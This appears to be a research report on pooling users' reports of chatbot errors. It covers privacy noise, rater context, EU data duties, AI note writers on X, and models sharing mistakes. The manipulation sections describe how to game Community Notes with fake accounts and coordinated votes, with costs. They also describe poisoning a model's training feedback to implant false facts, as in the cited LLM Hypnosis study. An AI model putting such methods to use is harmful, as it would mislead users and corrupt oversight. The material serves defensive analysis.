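Suppose each user may report one claim, and users trust the company to collect the reports. Before publishing, the company adds noise from a Laplace distribution to each count. This distribution is symmetrical around zero, and larger values become exponentially rarer. At ε = 1, the chance that the noise exceeds a number *t* is 0.5*e*⁻ᵗ. For one claim, that hardly matters, because the noise exceeds 5 only about once in 300 times. But if the company publishes counts for a million candidate claims, some that nobody reported will get high counts by chance. The expected number above *t* is

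$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.5\,e^{-t}$$

which equals 1 when *t* is about 13.1. With a cutoff there, the published list would include about one claim that nobody had disputed. A claim with ten real reports would make the list only 2% of the time, and one with 16 reports would make it 97% of the time. So a claim needs roughly 13 or more reporters to stand out.

If users don't trust the company, each can randomise their own report before sending it. To keep ε at 1, they answer truthfully with a probability of 73% and give the opposite answer otherwise. Among a million users, about 269,000 would then report a claim that nobody had actually disputed. The company can subtract the expected number of false answers and rescale the rest, but the actual number varies by chance. The typical error in the final count, measured as a standard deviation, is

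$$\frac{\sqrt{n\,e^{\varepsilon}}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}=\frac{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times 2.718}}{1.718}\approx 960 \text{ reports}$$

This applies even to a single claim that the company named in advance. To limit false alarms to 5%, the company would have to ignore any count below about 1,600. Searching a million claims would require a much higher cutoff.

These numbers are easier to interpret when converted to numbers of wrong answers. The table uses the same assumed rate as the earlier example of a million answers, one report for every hundred wrong answers.

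| Protection | Reports a claim needs | Wrong answers needed to produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group of 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Trusted collector adds noise, a million claims | About 13 | 1,300 |
| Each of a million users randomises a report on one claim | About 1,600 | 160,000 |

The trusted collector's cutoff is surprisingly low, below a simple minimum of 50. But this assumes one report per person. If each person could report ten claims, the noise would have to be ten times as large, and the cutoff would rise to about 131. Publishing new counts every week would also weaken the privacy guarantee for anyone who reported repeatedly. The company would also need identity checks to stop one person from filing reports through several accounts.

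Noisy counts also don't protect the wording of the claims. If the list includes "the landlord at 14 Mill Lane can keep the deposit", it exposes somebody's conversation whatever count appears beside it. The company would need to draw the list from public sources or limit it to claims that many people had reported in similar terms.

### Errors that too few people report

All of these protections make common errors easier to detect than rare ones. Suppose a chatbot tells 100,000 people the wrong release date for a film, and tells 200 people with a rare disease the wrong dose of their medicine. If 1% of each group reports the error, the company gets 1,000 reports about the film and two about the medicine. The film error easily passes the cutoff for a trusted collector, but the medicine error has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing. A minimum group size of 50 would exclude the medicine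 error altogether.

The problem affects most errors that depend on personal circumstances, such as wrong advice about an unusual visa or a false claim about a private individual. Technical errors that only specialists recognise can also fall below the cutoff, even if they appear in thousands of answers. Raising ε lowers the cutoff, but a claim with two reports would still fall below it. Even at ε = 5, where one report could change the probability of a published result by a factor of 148, the cutoff for a million claims would be about 2.6.

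A company that already stores the conversations doesn't have to apply the same cutoff internally. It could publish protected counts of widespread errors, and ask people who report rare ones whether a small team of qualified reviewers may look at the answer. This gives up some privacy to check errors that could do serious harm, and leaves the decision to the person at risk of exposure.

### Giving raters enough context

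Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her mother Ruth can take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day for a sore back. She mentions that Ruth is 84, weighs 43 kg and lives at 9 Park Row. The chatbot says yes. That dose is 4 grams a day, the usual maximum for adults, but it may be too much for someone so light. The user learns this from a pharmacist and reports the chatbot's answer.

| What raters receive | Can they judge the answer? | What it exposes |
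|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | Yes | Ruth's name, address and health, and anything else her daughter mentioned |
| The conversation without names, ages, places or measurements | No, because Ruth's weight is missing | Little, though the rest of the chat may still identify her |
| "A woman in her eighties who weighs under 50 kg can safely take 4 grams of paracetamol a day" | Yes | Very little |

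The rewritten claim works best here because it replaces exact details with ranges and leaves out everything irrelevant. But whoever rewrites the claim has to know which details matter. If a model dropped the weight, raters would probably approve the answer, and the system would record a justified report as a mistake. The user could check the wording before it left the conversation, but she may not know that her mother's kidney problems, which she mentioned ten messages earlier, also affect the dose. Reviewers inside the company would therefore need to compare a sample of rewritten claims with the originals.

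Some answers can't be turned into a general claim. If a chatbot misreads clause 14 of a tenant's lease, raters need to see that clause. If it invents a criminal record for somebody's neighbour, a rewritten version would either repeat the accusation or leave nothing to check. In these cases, the company would have to ask for consent to share the relevant passage.

Pressing thumbs-down currently counts as permission to use the whole conversation. A better form would show the user exactly what would leave the chat, and ask separately about sharing it with company staff and with outside raters. Fewer people would probably report if they had to take this extra step. If only a third of the people behind the 500 justified reports in the earlier example agreed, raters would see about 167 of them, and the missing ones would tend to concern the most sensitive subjects. Even if the daughter consents,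 sharing details about Ruth may still be unfair.

### Data protection duties

In the European Union, a company that collects personal data must tell people at the time how it will use the data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that this duty applies even if the recipient of the data can't identify anyone. As Constantin points out, the duty therefore applies whether or not a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt. An AI company that planned to send disputed answers to a panel would have to tell users beforehand, even if it removed their names.

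The company also needs a legal basis for each use. Google relies mainly on its "legitimate interests" when it uses Gemini chats to improve its services, and on consent for some features, such as using audio recordings. Explicit consent would be a safer basis for passing conversations to volunteers outside the company, because legitimate interests less clearly cover that use, particularly when the conversations concern health, which EU law protects more strictly.

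People also have rights over data about them. According to Google's notice, laws such as the EU's may allow users to demand the correction of inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers. Someone whom a chatbot has falsely described could then seek a correction regardless of how many others report the error. The rights that King and colleagues list for people in California include asking a company what data it has collected about them and having that data corrected or deleted.

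Deletion can conflict with other protections. A company that has separated a report from the user's account may be unable to find it if the user asks to delete it. Claim matching stores conversations as embeddings, which creates another copy to track. Zweifel-Keegan warns in *A view from DC* that personal information stored this way can be hard to delete. A company could avoid part of the problem by storing embeddings only of approved corrections and comparing them with conversations when needed.

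Finding the people who received a known false claim would require searching old chats, and OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had no system for searching large sets of stored conversations for specific content. The News Plaintiffs allege that it had already run such searches and held 78 million conversations without identifying details. If they are right, the search is more practical than OpenAI suggested. It would still have to happen before the conversations were deleted. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, and OpenAI may keep temporary ChatGPT chats for up to 30 days. A verdict that took raters four days would come too late for anyone who had asked in a temporary Gemini chat.

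## How easily could the system be manipulated?

If users' reports can change what a chatbot tells other people, someone will try to abuse those reports. A supplement maker might want chatbots to repeat a false health claim, and a party's supporters might want to hide an accurate correction about their candidate. Someone who just wants the system to fail can waste its raters' time.

| Aim | On Community Notes | In a system for private AI answers |
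|---|---|---|
| Promote a falsehood | Get a misleading note displayed | Get a false correction approved, or get the company to train on false feedback |
| Suppress a true correction | Vote down an accurate note | Vote down an accurate correction |
| Exhaust raters | Propose large numbers of worthless notes | Report large numbers of correct answers |

An attacker may run many accounts, coordinate votes with other real people, or be a single persistent user. Most of the evidence comes from Community Notes, because only AI companies can see the reports in private systems.

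### Promoting a weak note

Under bridging, extra votes from one camp barely raise a note's score. But a group can fake agreement between camps if its accounts have appeared to disagree about other notes.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used X's public data from January 2025 to estimate how many extra ratings recent notes would have needed to reach the display threshold. Among notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten. The figure was 7.0% if the fake raters were limited to fairly moderate viewpoints. Notes close to the threshold were much easier to promote, and no note that had already scored low enough to count as Not Helpful could reach the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. A low score doesn't prove that a note is false, so some of the vulnerable notes may have been accurate but disliked by one camp.

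The researchers estimate a cost of about $30 per note, nearly all of it for ten accounts with verified phone numbers at $3 each per month. Reusing the accounts would make each further note cheaper but the group easier to spot.

These results apply only to the core formula. X also looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four Helpful ratings from each camp. A displayed note also attracts new ratings, which may lead to its removal.

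Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, which added another safeguard, called population sample filtering, before they published. X now calculates a second score using only the ratings it has requested from contributors, and doesn't display a note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them about, so they need many more accounts. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, getting ten votes into the sample would take about 1,000 accounts and cost $3,000 a month. These figures are calculated, and nobody has published a test of the filter against real attackers.

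### Suppressing a true note

Most notes never reach the threshold for publication, so an attacker who wants to hide one often has little to do. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) ran X's public code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. When about 20% of the raters voted down every helpful note from one political side, the algorithm published almost none of those notes, while the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

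X's filter for unreliable raters didn't prevent this. In a related simulation, attackers voted down helpful notes from both sides. The filter removed most of the attackers when they were rare, but it failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because there were then enough of them to change the verdicts it uses to judge raters.

About 605,000 people a month write or rate notes on X, so 5% would be roughly 30,000 accounts. At $3 each, they would cost $90,000 a month, which a government could easily afford. In August 2026, X said it had found 200,000 suspected fake accounts from China (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). About 200 had posted in ways that could manipulate debate over US policy on AI and energy. There is no reported link to Community Notes, whose contributors need accounts at least six months old, but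 the case shows that networks of this size exist. Hiding a few particular notes would take far fewer accounts.

The best-documented real case involved only five accounts. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes how they worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from 84 tweets by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets and wrote notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the five accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, uncovered the operation through its own analysis but could not establish who was behind it.

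An unusually high share of the notes on these tweets disappeared. However, many notes on political posts disappear without an organised campaign, so it is hard to say how many the five accounts removed. Indicator also found that the accounts' arguments were not always wrong. The identical wording is stronger evidence of coordination than the votes, because real supporters of a party may vote alike without coordinating. A rule that excluded everyone who voted alike would exclude those supporters too.

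Even one very active person can have considerable influence. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, out of about 1.3 million. Of 152,565 displayed notes, 4,587 (3%) no longer qualified. Removing many ratings will push some borderline notes below the threshold, so this doesn't show that the ten were manipulating anything. But the most active tenth of raters were more politically one-sided than the rest, and active raters tended to return to notes about the same authors.

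### False reports and poisoned feedback

A private system would also have to deal with false reports. In the earlier example, a chatbot company received 1,450 reports per million answers, 500 of them justified. If an attacker added 10,000 reports of correct answers, the share that were justified would fall from 34% to about 4%. Sending each added report to 15 raters would take 150,000 ratings, though grouping the reports by claim would reduce this.

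A company that trains directly on feedback has a more serious problem, because a false report can affect the model without any rater approving it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that feedback from a single ordinary user could implant false facts in small open-weight models trained on it. This happened mostly in tests where the model chose between two answers. Invented facts appeared in open-ended answers only after very large amounts of such feedback. The researchers could not test the safeguards of commercial systems.

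The experiment is a good reason not to treat a thumbs-up as evidence that an answer is true, but it doesn't show that one person could manipulate ChatGPT or Gemini the same way. Their developers may filter feedback or limit how much any account contributes.

### Defences and their costs

An AI company can borrow the idea behind X's new filter by deciding who rates each claim. Suppose honest raters are right 65% of the time and attackers always vote for the wrong verdict. If five attackers can pick a claim and join ten honest raters, the majority will be right only 26% of the time, compared with 89% for 15 honest raters. If the company instead draws 15 people at random from a large pool, the result depends on how much of the pool the attackers control:

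| Share of the pool that attackers control | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 1% | 88% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 56% |

In a pool of 1,000, the same five attackers would be only 0.5% of raters and would have little influence. But random assignment makes it harder to match claims to raters who know the subject. The company could draw at random from a smaller group of experts, such as pharmacists, but an attacker would need fewer accounts to control a large share of it.

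**Rater reputation.** A company can give less weight to raters with poor records. The quality-sensitive matrix factorization that Goyal and colleagues propose does this gradually, whereas X's filter either keeps or drops a rater. In their main data, the lowest 1% of raters would have less than half the usual influence, and the top 1% nearly one and a half times as much. The researchers then altered the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 real contributors to simulate people who vote by party, at random or always in favour. In a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one unaltered rater, the method gave the altered rater less weight about 96% of the time.

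Coordinated attacks were harder to stop. When groups of 10 to 80 established raters voted down good notes from the other side, the average squared change in the notes' scores was 8–39% smaller with the new method than with the standard model. Because the changes were squared, a 39% reduction means that the typical change shrank by only about 22%. The researchers did not report how many notes would have stayed on display.

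Attackers can also build up a reputation by rating honestly for months, then use the extra influence on a few important claims. This method gives new raters normal weight. Starting them near zero would make fake accounts less useful, but the system would learn more slowly from honest newcomers. Like X's filter, the method can also penalise an expert who disagrees with the consensus.

The company could cap the number of reports each account can file. With a cap of five a month, filing 10,000 false reports in a month would take 2,000 accounts, or about $6,000 a month at the price in *Gaming Consensus*. Nudo and colleagues similarly suggest capping the activity of X's busiest raters. A cap would also prevent a pharmacist who found 20 real errors in a month from reporting them all, so the company could raise it for people whose reports usually turn out to be right. Caps only work if one person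 can't easily open many accounts, but stricter identity checks may deter people from reporting answers about their health.

A few extreme scores can distort the mean, but the median, or middle score, is harder to shift. Suppose ten honest raters give a claim 2 out of 7 for accuracy and five attackers give it 7. The mean rises from 2 to 3.7, while the median stays at 2. The median offers less protection when honest raters disagree, because a few attackers can then shift it. An informed minority's scores also have little effect on the median.

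Laprevotte limits the weight of each rating instead, so that no account can have an outsized effect on a note. The precedent rule could also require notes to withstand more than one extra hostile rating, but then fewer notes would qualify.

**Delayed effect.** Waiting for more ratings gives honest people time to outvote an attacker. According to Laprevotte, X's current formula in effect starts each note with about nine ratings that find no merit in it. After accounting for leniency and viewpoint, the average approval needed for a note with *k* ratings is

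$$0.40\left(1+\frac{8.97}{k}\right)$$

This comes to 0.76 with 10 ratings and 0.47 with 50. A small group therefore has trouble promoting an obscure note, but good notes that few people have seen are also held back. X also locks a note's status after two weeks, which protects old notes from new attacks but can make a mistaken verdict permanent.

Delay could be dangerous when a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose. The company could put a temporary warning on an answer as soon as reports arrive. However, an attacker could then cast doubt on correct medical advice just by reporting it.

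**Checking reports against sources.** The best protection against false corrections is probably to look for evidence before changing anything in response to a report. Ten thousand reports that a vaccine is dangerous would prompt someone to check the claim, but wouldn't count as evidence for it. Checking takes time, and a report may be right even if no public source supports it. Attackers can also publish false sources, as researchers did when they invented "bixonimania" to test chatbots. Reviewers would need to judge how reliable a source is and where it got its information.

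### Openness or secrecy?

X's openness helps attackers, even though it releases notes and ratings after a 48-hour delay. They can study how the software is likely to place an account and which notes are close to the threshold. Selvam and colleagues estimate that building a model to predict this costs almost nothing, and they see no way to make it more expensive without making Community Notes less transparent.

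Truong and colleagues could test only X's version, because Meta and TikTok keep theirs closed. X's openness let them measure the weakness, and let other researchers examine the influence of the busiest raters. Its public records of who rated what also make it possible to trace a group like the one in the UK election. If five people did the same with reports about a chatbot's answers, only the company could discover it.

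Secrecy does help, though, because people attacking a closed system can't see whether their votes counted, how close they came to succeeding or which accounts the company has begun to ignore. They would have to learn by trial and error, and each failed attempt would give the company more evidence. This is a good reason to keep the exact rules for detecting suspicious accounts private.

But secrecy doesn't stop an attacker from asking the chatbot the same question to see whether the answer has changed, or stop someone who only wants to waste raters' time. Meta's system is closed, yet Laprevotte reports that Meta found it too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand its pilot to more countries. Meta nevertheless began the test in Latin America in September 2026.

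Random assignment reduces the need for secrecy, because an attacker who knows exactly how the company chooses raters may still be unable to predict which claims a particular account will get. The company could therefore publish its scoring rules in advance and release the approved claims and ratings after a delay. Independent auditors could examine the private reports under a duty of confidentiality.

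Public data could also reveal a campaign before anyone knew who was behind it. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, coordinated attackers reduced the share of targeted notes that X's algorithm published from about 20% to 1%. An outsider could notice such a drop, but would first have to sort the notes by political side, and the algorithm's estimates of viewpoint can be too inaccurate for this. The drop might also have an innocent cause, such as a run of badly written notes.

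### Manipulation by the company

An AI company could manipulate its own system without fake accounts, by ignoring reports about an embarrassing error, choosing sympathetic raters or raising the threshold for corrections that might expose it to a lawsuit. Defences against outsiders also give the company more discretion, because it can describe inconvenient reports as a coordinated attack, a claim that users of a closed system couldn't check.

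X's owner, Elon Musk, said in February 2025 that Community Notes were "being gamed" (Indicator, 2025). An owner who dislikes the results can change the rules. X's public code and data make it harder to do this unnoticed, because outsiders can rerun the scoring and compare the results with the notes on display. But Nudo and colleagues caution that they couldn't reproduce everything in the live system, which may include undocumented rules.

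X also influences which notes people get to rate. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* warned that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By October 2026, according to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), X itself ran the six AI note writers that dominated the system. People still rate these notes, so X can't publish whatever it likes. But a company that supplies most of the notes can affect which subjects get attention, even if the vote on each note is fair.

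Outsiders could test a closed chatbot system by using it. A consumer group might report 100 answers that experts had found to be wrong, including some that were embarrassing to the company, and see how many it corrected. If the company fixed 80% of the ordinary errors but only 20% of the embarrassing ones, it should have to explain the difference. For a fair comparison, the group would need to match the two kinds of error for difficulty. It would also need to spread the reports over many ordinary accounts, so that the company couldn't recognise the test and treat it differently. The company's software might flag these reports as a coordinated attack, so an independent auditor should know about the test in advance.

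## Can AI systems do part of the checking?

An AI checker could read a private answer without showing the conversation to another person. It could check every answer without tiring or waiting for the user to suspect a mistake. Most of the evidence on how well such checkers work comes from public posts on X, where AI systems have drafted notes since September 2025.

### How X divides the work

X lets the public run AI note writers, but only people rate the notes. A new AI writer starts with practice notes, and software checks whether the links in the latest 50 work and whether the wording is abusive or opinionated. Once the writer passes, contributors see its notes labeled as AI-written, and X scores them with its usual formula. An AI writer with a good record may submit up to 500 notes a day, while one whose notes keep failing gets a much smaller quota.

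The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which its developers describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It picks up posts when users request a note or ask Grok whether the post is true. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X and draft up to three notes each, and other models try to reject the drafts. One of these compares screenshots of the post and its sources, so a note claiming that a photo is old needs a source that shows the same photo. In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts from its largest pool of candidates. It submitted notes on 8,981 of them, and X displayed notes on 946.

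People still decide which notes appear, but software increasingly selects the notes they rate. The Community Writer deletes a note after as few as three ratings if a model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. This saves volunteers a lot of time. In June, the Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of displayed notes. However, the system may delete a correct note because its first three raters disliked it.

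### Are AI notes better than human ones?

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok gathered evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts.

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. But the AI notes usually came later, because X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and X's formula holds back notes with few ratings.

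To get around this problem, the researchers compared individual ratings, counting Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. When the same person had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, rated the AI note higher 15.8% of the time and rated the human note higher 13.2% of the time. So this AI writer did slightly better than the volunteers, mostly among neutral and left-leaning raters.

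Raters more often praised the AI notes for good sources and neutral wording. They ticked "Incorrect" about equally often for both kinds, so the study doesn't show that AI notes were more accurate. The AI writer did especially well on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

AI writers look much better in a larger comparison. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Volunteers submitted 304 ratings for every displayed AI note and 908 for every displayed human note.

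Part of this gap arises because the study counted human notes arguing that a post was not misleading, which made up 17.6% of the human total. X never displays such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Without them, the human display rate rises to about 10.8%. AI writers also have to pass a test and then work mainly on posts that users have already questioned, whereas the human average includes beginners writing about any post they choose.

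X's developers made a fairer comparison with "top writers", the 3.5% of active human writers who have earned that status. In June, 29% of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that reached Helpful status, compared with 17% for top writers. Some of that higher share comes from deleting weak notes early, before they collect more ratings.

### When people revise an AI draft

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which the AI model Grok drafts a note after an experienced contributor flags a post. Other contributors rate the note and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions written for 10,600 posts up to early May.

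X displayed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. Counting posts instead of note versions would raise the 1.8% to 3.3% at most. The lower rate doesn't show that human suggestions made the notes worse, because collaborative notes had a median of only five raters and a note effectively needs about ten ratings to reach Helpful status. About three quarters of the posts had no other proposed note, so they may have been harder to check or less widely seen. Each revision also has to collect new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second.

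Final versions scored higher than first drafts on average, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim were among the most useful. But the overall improvement may be partly luck, because X replaces badly rated drafts more readily than well-rated ones. If a draft scored badly by chance, the next one would probably score better even if the suggestion was useless. An AI company that wants people to improve its corrections would probably do better to collect their suggestions before the rating starts.

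### Who writes the notes now

The share of displayed notes written by AI rose to about half within a few months. Indicator reported that AI writers produced an average of 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, and that eight AI writers produced 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, the Community Writer alone produced 52%.

These AI writers are less independent of one another than they appear. The Community Writer uses several accounts, and DiResta found in October that X runs all six of the leading AI writers. If Grok misunderstands a subject, the same mistake could appear in notes from several seemingly separate writers.

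X's developers describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. In the R Street data, volunteers kept writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, while the monthly number of AI notes rose from 93 to 8,109 between September 2025 and February 2026. X's later figures suggest that AI notes have replaced some human notes among those displayed. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% in the year to September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, people wrote at most 48% of the new total:

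$$0.48 \times 1.86 \approx 0.89$$

The number of human notes displayed would then have fallen by at least 11%. One explanation is that people see a good AI note and don't bother to write their own. X's developers give this explanation for the 42% of posts with Helpful notes that had no human proposal. Leaving these notes to AI may be a sensible use of volunteers' time, but the system also needs the volunteers to stay and rate notes.

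### Asking Grok instead

Many people on X skip Community Notes and reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" Grok typically answers within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and another AI tool, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a sample of 47,899 such requests to Grok from January and February 2026. They narrowed it to 29,294 posts that were still online and were not replies. Only 3.3% of those posts had a displayed note. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% of the posts true. Community Notes can't help people who doubt a true post: contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them. An AI checker can tell people that their doubt was mistaken, which would matter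 for private answers if, as in the earlier example, about two thirds of user reports concern correct answers.

Grok answers quickly, but it named or linked to a source in only 30.4% of its answers and mostly referred to unnamed reports or searches. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (June 2025) described its difficulties during a conflict that produced a lot of recycled and AI-generated footage. Indicator advises against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story, although Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts.

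Professional fact-checkers also disagree about many of these posts. In the first version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's replies on X matched a fact-checker's rating 54.5% of the time, while two fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. According to Wack and Warren, the figures in a later version with 188 posts were 57.9% for the model Grok-3 and 59.3% for fact-checkers. On that measure, Grok-3 was about as reliable as another professional, but fact-checkers still disagreed with each other about 41% of the time.

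Grok may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Zhou and Hou used the three months before X introduced Grok to predict how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the prediction. Three months is a short period for estimating a trend, and other changes at X could have contributed. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes and suspect that people are using chatbots instead, but caution that they haven't shown cause and effect. *Asking Grok* (2026) found little overlap between the posts people asked Grok about and those Community Notes covered, so many of the questions might never have led to a note.

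### What human raters still add

People are better than current AI writers at recognising when a post doesn't need a correction. In the R Street data, "note not needed" was the most common complaint in unfavourable ratings of AI notes. One AI note gave the correct origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. Another confirmed that a public figure was at a conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there.

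Raters can also stop a false note from appearing. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. A draft correction can therefore do harm as soon as raters see it, which is a reason to check it against sources first.

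People can get some evidence that software can't. DiResta built an AI note writer for claims about the US midterms and found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Election officials may also explain an incident in a Facebook post that her system can't retrieve. If something happened an hour ago, there may be nothing to retrieve until someone with direct knowledge investigates. DiResta approves each note herself before submitting it.

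Professional fact-checkers have similar concerns. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 of them for *Fact-checking at a crossroads*. Many welcomed AI for drafting notes and finding earlier fact checks, but they worried about invented sources and missing local context, and wanted a person to approve notes before publication. Fact-checkers have a professional interest in keeping people involved, but their worry about context matches complaints from X's raters.

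Human raters reject some accurate notes as well as bad ones. DiResta describes how people and AI systems both proposed notes on false claims of rigged vote counting in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Officials and the Associated Press had disputed the claims, but none of the notes passed. An AI checker in a private chat wouldn't need agreement between political camps, so it could correct such a claim immediately. But the user would have to trust the checker without knowing whether anyone else agreed with it.

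### Mistakes that two models share

A second model is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Comparing chatbots' answers would expose an error like the three different expansions of "PGGB". But all three chatbots called the fake Ryanair picture real, so comparing their answers would have made the wrong answer seem more certain.

Models probably share errors for some of the same reasons that people do. They learn from much of the same text, and their searches may find the same false web page. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't remove shared errors. One of the Community Writer's filters is a customised version of Grok that judges each draft five times. This evens out random variation, but Grok also wrote the draft. If Grok has a fixed misconception, all five runs may approve the note, just as a larger crowd doesn't correct a false belief that most of its members share.

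Comparisons of Grok and Perplexity give a rough idea of how often models from different companies agree. In 2025, according to Renault and colleagues, the two systems gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called a claim true and the other called it false. On a smaller sample, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The systems agreed with each other no more often than with the fact-checkers, which suggests that they weren't simply repeating each other's mistakes.

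In the newer comparison, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge 594 posts that Grok had already judged. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, among the claims Perplexity could resolve. The posts and rating scales differed from those in the 2025 study, so the higher figures don't prove that the systems have become more alike. They also don't show which system was right when the two disagreed, or how often both were wrong.

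Human notes can spread a model's errors too. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes cited Grok. Someone who sees a wrong answer from Grok and a note that repeats it may think two separate sources agree.

### A second model for private answers

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 50,000 are wrong, as in the earlier example. A second model catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct answers. These rates are invented, but they show what shared mistakes and better chatbots would change:

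| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second model catches 80% of all errors | 40,000 | 10,000 | 19,000 | 68% |
| Half of the errors are shared, and it catches only 20% of those | 25,000 | 25,000 | 19,000 | 57% |
| Only 1% of answers are wrong, and it catches 80% of the errors | 8,000 | 2,000 | 19,800 | 29% |

Even if the second model shared some of the chatbot's mistakes, it would find far more errors than users, whose reports revealed only 500. But a company that tested its checker only on another chatbot's errors could expect the first row's result and get the second's. It would need to test the checker on its own chatbot's errors, which people had independently confirmed.

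Because the second model raises many false alarms, it would be better to have it show the user the disputed sentence and a link to the evidence than to let it silently rewrite answers. This would also help the user judge whether the objection was sound. People's reactions to a check can depend on its source. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact checks made people's beliefs more accurate. However, reactions to Grok's checks split along party lines when people knew that Grok had written them, while reactions to Perplexity's checks did not.

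The tendency to take jokes literally could be a bigger problem in private chats, where people ask chatbots for stories, advertising slogans and speeches for characters who are supposed to be wrong. A checker given only one sentence might "correct" a villain's lie, so it would need enough of the conversation to show what the user had asked for. It would also have trouble checking answers about a lease or a local office's rules if the relevant document wasn't online or the website blocked automated access.

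A chatbot company can keep conversations on its own servers by checking answers with one of its own models, but that model is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the one that wrote the answer. Another company's model might be more independent, but using it would normally mean sending that company the conversation. The chatbot company could instead send only a rewritten claim without personal details, or run another developer's openly released model on its own servers. Neither approach would help much if both models relied on the same false web page.

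Checking every answer would also be expensive. At the prices Forethought used in 2025, checking a million 450-word answers would cost between $100,000 and $1 million. An AI company could save money by checking only answers that could cause serious harm if wrong, such as those about drug doses, and a random sample of the rest.

The second model could also sort users' reports before any person read them. In the earlier example, the company received 500 justified reports and 950 mistaken ones. If the model supported 80% of the justified reports and 10% of the mistaken ones, it would forward 400 justified reports and 95 mistaken ones to human reviewers. They would have about a third as many reports to read, and 81% of those would be justified.

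Users' reports are most valuable when they contain information that the models lack. If half of the justified reports concerned mistakes that both models made, and the second model recognised only 20% of those, it would discard at least 40% of all justified reports. AI judges can also overlook a correction that a user has stated explicitly. With users' consent, people should therefore read a random sample of the reports that the model rejects, and any report that includes a credible source should go to a person even if it contradicts both models.

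## Does pooled feedback make AI models more accurate?

A company can use feedback to test new models, to reward some answers over others in training, or to correct a particular answer or fact. OpenAI's newer models make fewer errors in conversations that users of older models had flagged. But many things change between models, so these results don't show that the feedback caused the improvement. In 2025, training on user ratings helped make one of OpenAI's models worse.

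### Testing new models on old mistakes

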